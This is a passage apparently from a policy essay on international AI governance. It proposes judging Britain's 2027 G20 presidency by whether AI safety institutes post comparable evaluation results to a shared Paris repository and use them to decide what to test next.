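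Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 sets a date for checking the promises. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that AI will be at the heart of the presidency, and the foreign secretary told the Security Council that Britain was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another statement would be easy to produce and would prove little. Use of the Paris repository would be better evidence. At least one institute's work will have changed if, by the end of 2027, two institutes have posted results there in the same format and a third has used them to decide what to test next.
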